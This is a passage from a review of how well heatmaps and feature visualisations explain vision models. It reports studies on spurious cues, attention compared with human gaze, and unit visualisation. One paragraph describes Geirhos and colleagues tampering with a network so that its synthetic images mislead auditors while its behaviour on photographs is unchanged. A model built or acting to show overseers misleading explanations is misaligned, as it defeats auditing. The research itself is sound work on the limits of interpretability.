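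$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{q}{q_{\text{noise}}}$$

For LLaVA, $q$ is 0.156 and the bound is 77.5 per cent, which implies that $q_{\text{noise}}$ is about 0.69. If the test is negative in at least 69 per cent of cases where the evidence is missing, then a negative rate of 15.6 per cent means that evidence is missing in at most 0.156 / 0.69, or about 22.5 per cent, of errors. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0 per cent.

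This reasoning assumes that the test detects evidence at least as often in the noisy images as when the evidence is truly missing. This assumption could fail if the test responds to what is typical of an object. A vector that encodes only "banana" might rank "yellow" highly even if the model had encoded nothing about this banana's colour.

As a further check, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from every text position to the object's patches. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors with detected evidence, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The difference supports their distinction between the two kinds of error, but three quarters of the errors that looked fixable remained. Both rates cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how many right answers the change would make wrong.

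If these estimates are right, most of these errors happen when the model turns the encoded colour into a word. A map over the image can't show that step, so a map that accurately showed where the model had found the traffic light would look fine even though the answer was wrong. This may also help explain why attention did so poorly at separating hallucinated words from supported ones in Sun and colleagues' captioners.

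### Maps that exposed a wrong reason

A map may still help find a flaw in a model that affects many outputs. Grad-CAM's developers trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The classifier did well on further pictures from the same source but reached only 82 per cent accuracy on a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the classifier labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, while keeping the class sizes the same, accuracy rose to 90 per cent.

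The maps showed only that the face mattered. Linking the face to gender also required the pattern of errors and the imbalance in the data, and the improvement after retraining is the strongest evidence that the link was right. A table of errors by gender might have led to the same diagnosis, but someone would have needed a reason to make one, which the maps provided.

Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, studied a similar problem in captions. They trained a captioner on photographs in which men outnumbered women by about three to one. It used the wrong gender for 34 per cent of the women but only 4 per cent of the men. They suspected that it often inferred gender from a person's surroundings, such as a kitchen or a snowboard. To check, they made a Grad-CAM map for the word "man" or "woman", and an occlusion map showing how far the word's log probability fell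 when each part of the image was covered.

In photographs of men, the brightest point lay on a person only 34 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM and 40 per cent with occlusion, compared with just under 20 per cent for random points. The finding is more convincing because two very different methods agree. When the brightest point missed the person, it fell more often on umbrellas, benches and suitcases for the word "woman", and on trucks, couches and pizzas for "man".

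Some of these maps belonged to captions with the right gender. In such cases, a heatmap can provide evidence that the model relied on the background. Because the caption is correct, checking it would not reveal this.

Burns and colleagues then changed the training. When they masked the person out of the picture, they penalised the model for any difference between its probabilities for "man" and "woman":

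$$C = \big|\,p(\text{woman}) - p(\text{man})\,\big|$$

When the person was visible, they rewarded the model for clearly preferring the right word of the two. A neutral word such as "person" remained an option in both cases. The share of women described with the wrong gender fell from 34 to 13 per cent, while the share of men stayed at about 4 to 5 per cent. Part of the improvement came from the new model using neutral words more often. For "man", the share of maps with their brightest point on a person rose to 45 per cent with Grad-CAM and 51 per cent with occlusion.

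So the improved model's maps still missed the person about half the time, and it's hard to know how much of that came from bias and how much from errors in the maps. In another test, which avoids this problem, the people were masked out, and the improved model still wrote "man" about twice as often as "woman". The other versions the paper gives figures for had man-to-woman ratios of 2.87 and 3.45.

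### Cues nobody suspects

In both cases the bias was of a familiar kind, and the highlighted regions were easy to interpret. A spurious cue (a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it) is harder to find when nobody knows what it might be.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) first gave a network an obvious cue by placing every bird in its training set against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified empty backgrounds as "bird" or "dog" with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned the cue. Most of the heatmap methods they tried correctly gave the background substantial importance.

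They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

| Heatmap | Normal model | Model that relied on the background | Model trained with wrong labels |
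|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the background model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended it. They rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Users have no such visible error to notice when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show how much the maps contributed to the lower ratings.

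Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three kinds of cue in X-rays and dog photographs: a small text tag, stripes and a blurred background. To test whether a model relied on a cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as spurious if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the class associated with the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did.

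When the image contained the tag, heatmaps of the spurious models marked it fairly well. They were much less reliable for the blur, which isn't a distinct object to highlight. Even a faithful heatmap can't mark the tag on an image without one, so a viewer who doesn't suspect hospital tags has to come across a tagged image by chance, look at the map for the right class, and realise that the bright corner matters.

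Adebayo and colleagues tried to measure whether untagged images might still give a warning, by comparing the heatmaps of spurious and normal models on them. They concluded that the maps gave no clear warning, but their numbers are ambiguous. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, a range they class as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. That difference may not reveal a problem, though, because a person inspecting one model has no normal version to compare it with, and noisy maps may differ between any two networks.

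The maps also produced false positives. In tagged images, all four methods gave the tag considerable importance even when the model ignored it. A tag highlighted in a map is therefore a reason to test whether the model relies on it, but doesn't prove that it does.

The experiment with people gives firmer evidence. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on concepts the user defines with example images, and a list of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The median ratings were as follows.

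| Aid | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the other aids were ineffective, which is fair if the goal is to stop a bad model from being released. But the heatmaps had some value. Without a warning, people who saw them rated the spurious model one point lower than people who saw only predictions, a statistically significant difference that lowered the rating from recommending the model to being undecided.

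*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the negative result is. It proposes another way to measure whether an explanation can reveal an unknown cue, and argues that some explanations may be effective. But a measure of how much information an explanation contains can't show that people will notice that information, and the failure in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment was that people didn't reject the model.

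Someone who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue, such as a tag in the image, can test this more directly than with a heatmap by adding the cue to a few hundred images, or removing it, and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of test to establish which of their models relied on a spurious cue. Heatmaps would be most useful before anyone suspects a cue, because they might suggest which one to test, but the evidence that they do this for unfamiliar cues is weak.

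## Do the maps match where people look, and does a match matter?

People who judge a heatmap by eye tend to compare it with the parts of the picture they would have looked at themselves. Researchers can make this comparison precise by recording where people look during the same task. The comparison is relevant to captioning because, as *Human Attention in Image Captioning* (He, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2019) points out, papers often present attention maps as "mimicking human attention".

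### Recording where people look

He and colleagues asked five people to describe 1,000 photographs aloud while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They then blurred each fixation (a point where the eyes rest) to make a heatmap. The participants fixated 96 per cent of the objects they described, but the map covers more than the caption needs because they mentioned only 44 per cent of the objects they fixated.

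*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) used a method that comes closer to recording what people need. Online workers saw a blurred photograph with a question and used the mouse to sharpen the regions that would help answer it. A second group then answered from the partly sharpened pictures. When the first group had known the answer while sharpening, the second group was right 78.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.0 per cent for the original photographs. The sharpened regions were therefore nearly sufficient for a person, though perhaps not all necessary.

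### Measuring the match

Several common measures of similarity capture different things. Rank correlation compares only how two maps order the positions. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the model's map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points people fixated, so a score of 0 means chance-level agreement. A third measure adds up the attention weight inside a region that people have outlined.

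Suppose a person looks most at a disc, second most at a dog, less at the grass and least at the sky. The table compares this gaze with a sharp map and an almost uniform one. For simplicity, NSS here counts only the fixations on the disc.

| Weights on disc, dog, grass, sky | Rank correlation | NSS | Weight on the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 1 | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 1 | 1.34 | 0.28 |

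The first two measures hardly distinguish the maps, although the second map is close to no attention at all.

People also tend to look at the middle of a picture, so a map with a bright centre matches their gaze fairly well whatever the picture contains. Shuffled AUC discounts this centre bias by testing whether the map ranks a fixated point above points that people fixated in other images. According to *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), this measure assumes that the model has no centre bias, which is often untrue.

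### Captioners and annotated regions

In *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016) tested Xu and colleagues' captioner on photographs in which people had drawn a box around whatever each noun phrase described. Their measure, attention correctness, is the share of a word's attention that falls inside the box:

$$AC(y_t) = \sum_{i \in R_t} \hat{\alpha}_{ti}$$

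Here $R_t$ is the box for word $y_t$, and $\hat{\alpha}_{ti}$ is the attention weight at position $i$ after enlarging the map to the size of the image. A phrase of several words gets the highest score among its words. Uniform attention is a natural baseline, and its score equals the fraction of the image that the box covers.

Liu and colleagues first made the model produce captions that people had written, so that every annotated phrase appeared. The model scored 0.384, compared with 0.321 for the baseline. This improvement is small, even though the maps look convincing in selected examples.

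They then trained the attention directly. For each annotated word, they spread a target weight $\beta_{ti}$ evenly over the box and added the penalty $-\sum_i \beta_{ti} \log \alpha_{ti}$, which is smallest when the model's attention equals the target. Correctness rose to 0.433, and the gain was largest for small objects. In model-generated captions, correctness for small objects was 0.120 for uniform attention, 0.248 for the ordinary model and 0.368 for the model with directly trained attention.

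The captions improved slightly. BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human captions, rose from 20.1 to 21.0 on Flickr30k. It rose from 26.9 to 27.6 on COCO, where Liu and colleagues derived the targets from object outlines and the similarity between words and object names.

They also divided the ordinary model's captions into thirds by attention correctness, and BLEU-4 was 28.1 in the top third and 25.4 in the bottom third. They take this as a sign that better attention goes with better captions. But object size could also produce this pattern. Correctness averaged 0.81 for large objects and 0.25 for small ones, so the top third probably contains many photographs dominated by one big object, which may be easier to describe.

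### Captioners and gaze

He and colleagues found no such relationship when they compared attention maps from the same kind of captioner with people's gaze. Across images, the correlation between caption quality and the match with gaze was 0.01. It was −0.05 for a measure that also compared the order in which people and the model attended to regions.

The match was modest. The captioner's attention, averaged over all words, had an NSS of 1.13 against the gaze of people describing the pictures. SalGAN, which predicts where people look when they have no task, scored 1.62. SalGAN had the advantage of training on human viewing data, but it has no captioning component, and people's gaze spreads more widely when they describe a picture than when they just view it.

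Das and colleagues found much the same for question answering. The rank correlation between two people's maps was 0.62. The better of two attention models had a correlation of only 0.26 with people's maps, compared with 0.50 for a program that predicts gaze without using the question and 0.46 for a plain spot in the centre of the image. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not correlate positively with the centre spot, the gaze predictor fell to −0.06 and the better model to 0.11. The model's attention was therefore weakly related to the question.

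Centre bias still complicates results for current models. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four captioners and compared their attention with the gaze of 22 people describing 200 photographs. Another 27 people described what somebody in the picture was paying attention to. For the first task, the table gives the rank correlation between model attention and human gaze as a percentage of the correlation between two people, which was only 0.25.

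| Map | Match with gaze (%) | Match after discounting the centre (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gaze on the other photographs | 94 | −3 |
| Captioner with a recurrent decoder | 89 | 54 |
| Captioner with a transformer decoder | 61 | 48 |
| Molmo 7B-D, best head | 94 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, best head | 66 | 32 |

The map in the first row was made without a model or the photograph in question, but it matches gaze better than the maps from any of the four captioners. The recurrent captioner's maps were almost uniform, as spread out as equal attention to 195 of the 196 patches, compared with about 26 for people's gaze. As in the four-cell example, rank correlation doesn't penalise this difference in spread. A high score is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a picture unrelated to the model can get one too.

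Molmo's match with gaze is more impressive because little of it comes from attention to the centre of the image. Christian and colleagues chose the attention head, one of 784, for its agreement with gaze, but they confirmed the match on separate images, so selection alone doesn't explain it. The match still doesn't show that Molmo's captions depend on that head.

### Training a model to use the regions people use

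If models rely on the wrong evidence, human attention maps might teach them to use the right evidence. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried this on Anderson and colleagues' model, which attends to boxes around objects. They targeted language bias, such as answering "yellow" to "What colour are the bananas?" when the bananas in the picture are green. They used VQA-CP, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test. "Tennis" might be the usual answer to "What sport?" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a model that relies on the usual training answers does badly.

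Selvaraju and colleagues first trained the attention weights to rank image boxes as people did in Das and colleagues' maps. Accuracy on VQA-CP barely changed, from 39.5 to 39.4 per cent. They argue that attention only determines what the later layers receive, and that those layers can still ignore the highly weighted boxes and answer from the question. When they masked each box in turn and measured the change in the answer's score, the effects had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the attention weights, but 0.48 with the boxes' gradients.

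HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) therefore aligns the gradients instead. It computes the importance $\alpha^r$ of box $r$ by adding up the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the box. It then finds the set $S$ of all pairs of boxes that the model and people rank in opposite orders, and minimises

$$L = \sum_{(r',r)\in S} \big|\alpha^{r'} - \alpha^{r}\big| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

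where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If people rank the bananas above the market stall, but their gradients are 0.2 and 0.5, this pair adds 0.3 to the loss. Because the gradients depend on every layer between the boxes and the answer, the training also changes the layers after the attention step.

Training with human maps for about 6 per cent of the data raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 46.7 per cent. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the model now based its answers on the regions people used. Their measurements give limited support for this, since the rank correlation between the model's gradients and human maps on test images rose only from 0.007 to 0.06. A captioning model showed a larger rise in the correlation, from 0.008 to 0.17. Its captions improved slightly on a test with unusual combinations of objects and got slightly worse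 on the standard test.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, then ran the missing control. They trained HINT with random scores and with inverted human scores, which made it favour irrelevant regions.

| Regions used in training | Accuracy on VQA-CP (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.1 |
| Regions people used | 48.2 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 |
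| Random regions | 48.1 |

The gain evidently did not come from the human maps. Training with them lowered accuracy on the training data from 84.0 to 73.9 per cent, and Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra penalty only made the model rely less on its habitual answers. A cruder penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero, applied to 1 per cent of the training data, worked just as well (48.9 per cent). Even after training with human maps, the region that most influenced HINT's answer was among the three most relevant regions for only 30 per cent of its correct answers.

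If random regions produce the same gain, then in the failed attempt to train attention, the difference in accuracy between the two methods is a poor guide to which of them made the model use the right evidence. The masking experiment is better evidence against relying on attention weights, because it doesn't depend on that gain. Liu and colleagues' small improvement in captions is open to a similar doubt, because they did not compare it with training on random regions. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) partly credits its better performance to training on human gaze. The training raised the overlap between attention and gaze from 42 to 68 per cent, but a closer match alone can't establish the cause of the improvement.

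Human annotations can help a model under other training methods. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) also trained a model to answer correctly from the important regions alone and to be unsure without them. On a test with changed answer frequencies, accuracy rose from 36.8 to 43.8 per cent with the true regions and fell to 33.3 per cent with random ones.

### Asking a model where to look

Current vision-language models can also list points in a photograph to look at. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Han Zhang, September 2026) compared such answers with human fixations on 4,887 photographs. Ten people had searched each photograph for an object, and ten others had viewed it for a memory test. Zhang gave two models similar instructions, asked them to list the points they would examine, and combined 20 answers per photograph into a map. Zhang also made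 maps from the models' attention while they processed the same instructions. The table gives the maps' average correlations with human fixations.

| Task | Qwen3-VL-32B, answers | Qwen3-VL-32B, attention | Gemma-4-26B, answers | Gemma-4-26B, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, object present | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Search, object absent | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Memory test, same pictures as the first row | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

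The answers matched people better than the attention maps did in every case, although Zhang helped the attention maps considerably by choosing the layers that best matched human fixations on 54 pilot images and blanking out two corners where attention sinks lay. Both kinds of map also changed with the task, as people's gaze did. The match with people is more striking when the object was absent, because the models could not simply point at it.

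Yet the better match doesn't make the answers a better explanation of the models. When there was no bottle in a picture, Qwen often concluded this first and only then listed places where a bottle might be. The list resembled a human search, but Qwen had not reached its conclusion by checking those places in turn. Qwen also failed to predict the order in which people looked during search. Zhang warns that similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism. This also applies to closed models such as GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, which predicted where people look better than chance in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026). That study was small, with ten viewers and 33 images.

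### From a match to an explanation

Ying and colleagues tested whether a match with human annotations indicates that a model has answered correctly. For about four million answers to questions about computer-generated scenes, they measured how well the model's heatmap matched the relevant objects, which are known exactly in such scenes. They also measured faithfulness by keeping or removing the regions the heatmap ranked highest.

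Among the least faithful heatmaps, how closely a heatmap matched the relevant objects had essentially no relationship with whether the answer was right, but among the most faithful ones the relationship was strong. According to the fitted trend, an answer had about a 90 per cent chance of being right if its heatmap matched the objects as closely as possible, and about a 12.5 per cent chance if it matched them as poorly as possible.

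A heatmap that looks wrong can therefore be a useful warning, if it is faithful to the model. A method designed to produce maps people like could remove that warning without changing the model.

The relationship may be weaker in ordinary photographs, which often contain several kinds of evidence for the same answer. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a model that answered correctly while its heatmap highlighted the surface and lines of a sports court, whereas people had focused on the players. Using the human map as the standard would have cast doubt on a correct answer.

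There may be no human standard for wrong answers. Selvaraju and colleagues computed importance only for the correct answer because it is hard to define the correct evidence for an incorrect one. For example, if a model calls yellow bananas green, nobody can sharpen the regions a person would need to see to agree.

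## Do pictures of what a unit responds to help people understand it?

Heatmaps show where a network detected something, but not what it detected. To find that out, researchers often use feature visualisation, which makes a picture of what a single unit responds to. If the picture is useful, people who have seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph.

### Activation maximisation

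The usual way to make the picture is activation maximisation, which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009 and Simonyan and colleagues used for their class images. A program typically starts with an image of random noise and computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel. It then changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats both steps many times. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, this resembles training a network, except that the image changes instead of the weights.

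Without further constraints, the result tends to look like noise, although it activates the unit strongly. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for images that look unnatural:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big], \qquad x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$, $R(x)$ is the penalty, $\lambda$ sets its weight and $\eta$ is the step size. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) compares several constraints from earlier work. Some penalise extreme pixel values or differences between neighbouring pixels. Others blur the image or shift it by a few pixels during optimisation, which disrupts fine patterns that activate the unit only in one exact position.

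The constraints affect what the picture shows. For example, an image might have two pixels, $x$ and $y$, and a unit might have activation $3x + y$. With a penalty of $x^2 + y^2$ for extreme values, the best image is (1.5, 0.5) and the activation is 5. Adding a penalty of $4.5(x-y)^2$ for differences between neighbours changes the best image to (1.05, 0.95) and lowers the activation to 4.1. The unit still responds three times as strongly to $x$ as to $y$, but this is barely visible in the smoother picture.

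The starting image also affects the result, because the process finds a nearby maximum of the unit's response, not necessarily the highest one. A unit for grocery shops might respond both to shopfronts and to rows of vegetables. A single picture may then show only one of them or an unreadable mixture, so *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* makes a separate picture for each.

### Photographs and automatic labels

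A simpler approach is to run the network on thousands of photographs and look at the ones that activate the unit most. What these photographs show is easy to recognise, but much of it is irrelevant to the unit. A unit that responds to dogs' eyes and one that responds to dogs' whole faces could have almost the same top photographs. Supporters of synthetic images argue that optimisation avoids this problem because it adds only what raises the activation.

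*Network Dissection* (2017) replaces the person who looks at the photographs with a program. The program uses images in which people have outlined objects, parts, textures and other concepts. For each unit, it marks the areas with high activation and measures how much they overlap with each concept. If the unit's areas cover 100 pixels, dogs cover 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, then together they cover 200 pixels and the overlap is 50 out of 200, or 0.25. The unit gets the label of the concept that overlaps most, if that overlap exceeds a threshold. A unit that responds to something nobody outlined gets no label.

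These labels would mean little if random mixtures of units matched concepts just as well. To check, the researchers rotated the 256 channels of a late layer in AlexNet. Rotating two channels $a$ and $b$ by 45 degrees, for example, gives $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Rotation is reversible, so it loses no information, but as the rotation grew, fewer distinct concepts had a matching channel. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also found a significant drop in a second network. Single units are therefore a better place to look for recognisable concepts than random directions are.

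### Can people predict a unit's response?

For a long time, researchers judged synthetic images mainly by how convincing they looked. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested them on people. It used feature maps from GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), the classifier on which researchers had developed much of feature visualisation. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a feature map strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. To make the task as easy as possible, the researchers took the two photographs from opposite extremes of activation.

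Ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 92 per cent with photographs. Without references they scored close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. A second experiment with 23 participants found a larger gap. People with experience of such networks did no better than others. Results did not differ significantly between feature maps the researchers chose at random and ones they picked for their especially clear pictures.

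Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task, because participants could match them to similar-looking photographs without knowing which detail the unit responded to. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want to understand how a network responds to natural images. But that leaves open whether synthetic images are better at showing what causes a response.

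Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-pixel square covering part of it. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. The 323 online participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Each participant saw one kind of reference image, or none.

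| Experiment | No references (%) | Synthetic images (%) | Photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between photographs, 10 people | close to 50 | 82 | 92 |
| Choosing between photographs, 23 people | not reported | 72 | 91 |
| Choosing between occlusions | 60 | 67 | 66–67 |

Synthetic images helped in the occlusion task, but no more than photographs did. Mixing the two kinds did not help further, and neither did blurring everything in the reference photographs except the most important patch. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

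Participants without references scored above chance because some rules of thumb work for many units. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible gives 63 per cent, and participants who saw the pictures scored only about four points higher. However, the task is limited in how well it can test fine detail, because a square of fixed size may cover both the detail that matters and its surroundings. If a unit responds to a dog's eye, a square over the eye will probably hide much of the face too, so a precise picture would give participants little advantage over a rough one.

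### Newer models are no easier to understand

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger networks have clearer units, as one might expect because they have more units to devote to separate concepts. They repeated Borowski and colleagues' task for 767 units in nine models, with more than 1,900 participants. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images.

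With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent on every model. No model was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the newest designs were slightly harder. People also did better with photographs than with synthetic images on every model for which the researchers made both. Synthetic images helped more with a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to its input than with the ordinary version, but photographs were still far more helpful.

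The scores of about 80 per cent also depended on using extreme test photographs. For two models, the researchers made the task slightly harder by using a photograph at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs and came close to chance when they were synthetic. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, so there was no sign that the units behaved differently just below the top. People had learned to recognise the photographs that activated a unit most strongly but could not predict much about its response to ordinary ones.

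A later control experiment suggests that even the original scores were too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They could use the weakly activating references to rule out a photograph. If those references show corn, for example, the photograph of corn is probably the wrong choice.

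This reverses the order of the two models. ResNet-50 had scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 80 per cent, but ResNet-50 was 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 was about 26 points above its baseline. Elimination may also have inflated the advantage of photographs over synthetic images, since a photograph of corn is easier to recognise than a synthetic version. But it can't explain all of that advantage, because when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, people scored 73 per cent with a photograph and about 65 per cent with a synthetic image.

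### Pictures detached from normal behaviour

Participants can only learn from a synthetic image if it reflects how the unit works on photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that it need not. They gave a trained network a small group of extra units that responded differently to photographs than to the images that arise during activation maximisation. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its synthetic image showed a doughnut. They could also rearrange the synthetic images for a whole layer of Inception-V1, or replace them with the Mona Lisa. Rearranging them lowered accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

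This requires someone to tamper with the model, so it mainly concerns outside auditors who can't trust the developer. But it raised the question of whether ordinary networks also process the two kinds of image differently. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unmodified Inception-V1, using the units in its last layer. Each of these stands for one class, so it is clear what its picture should show. For every earlier layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for a synthetic image of a class and those for photographs of the same class. They put the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

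$$s = \frac{r_{\text{synthetic}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{different}}$ is the average correlation between two photographs of different classes. If these are 0.5 and 0.3, and the synthetic image has a correlation of 0.32 with photographs of its class, then $s$ is 0.1.

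Throughout roughly the first two thirds of the network, $s$ was close to 0. In those layers, the activations for a synthetic cat and a photographed cat differed about as much as those for a photographed pizza and a photographed cat. The similarity increased only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. They propose the measurement as a minimum test for new methods, similar to the randomisation check for heatmaps.

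That conclusion seems a little too broad. Photographs of aeroplanes resemble each other partly because they contain sky, so a synthetic image may score low because it leaves out the sky, which supporters of the technique would count as a strength. The experiment also covered only units in the last layer, while researchers mostly use the technique on units in middle layers. Still, a low score in layers that detect parts of objects is hard to dismiss, because a good synthetic picture of a cat should activate the same paw and ear detectors as a photograph of one.

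### What a maximum can prove

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about what anyone can infer from such pictures. In the theorem, a unit is a function $f$ that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1. The user gets the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, which is the best possible information of this kind. The user then has to predict the activation for any other image.

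Someone who always guesses halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule $D$ for interpreting the pictures can guarantee anything better. For every unit, there is another unit $f'$ with exactly the same pictures and values for which

$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(x)\big| \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

Two units could both give 1 to the same picture of a doughnut and 0 to the same grey square, while one gives almost 1 to nearly every photograph and the other gives almost 0. A user who sees only the doughnut and the square can't tell the units apart, so any prediction they make for a typical photograph must be wrong by about half the range or more for at least one unit.

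It doesn't help to know that the unit belongs to a neural network or that training fitted the network to data. The result also holds for functions that always rise with each input, and similar results hold for convex functions. In most of these cases, the user can't even be sure whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Exceptions arise when the user knows a great deal about the function, for instance that it is a straight line with one input or can change only very slowly.

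Like Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem on heatmaps, this is a worst-case result, and Borowski and colleagues' participants did predict responses well above chance. But their accuracy dropped sharply when the task was made slightly harder, which suggests that the problem also occurs in practice, because people learned little about a unit's other responses from seeing the extremes. The same should apply to the top photographs, which also show only one end of the range.

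### What researchers have found with them

The experiments measure what people learn from looking at a picture for a few seconds, but researchers mostly use the pictures to get ideas that they then test in other ways. In 2020, for example, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied units in Inception-V1 whose synthetic images showed curves. They checked whether the units responded to curves by using photographs and artificial curves at different angles, and found that each unit preferred a particular orientation. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues described units in the image encoder CLIP that respond to a subject such as Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and written words.

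In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) review how the pictures are used to debug and explain networks. They trace the idea to neuroscience, where researchers look for the stimulus that makes a cell fire most, and note that the methods used to make the pictures can also synthesise such stimuli for biological neurons.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that the pictures are useful for this kind of exploration. They advise using the pictures to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and combining the pictures with photographs and other methods. The low scores in the occlusion task are consistent with this, because a picture that suggests a unit detects curves is useful if it leads someone to test the unit with curves, even if most people could not have predicted the result.

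### Units that respond to several things

Some pictures are hard to interpret because the unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The photographs that activate it most strongly look like a random collection, and its synthetic image may show one of these things or blend several.

A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units. Like many other papers, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes concepts as directions in the space of activations. Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three things. Dogs produce the activations (1, 0), cars (0, 1) and flowers (0.71, 0.71). The first unit responds to dogs and also fairly strongly to flowers, so a large, clear flower could activate it more than a faint dog. The layer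 represents flowers through both units together, so no single unit stands for them.

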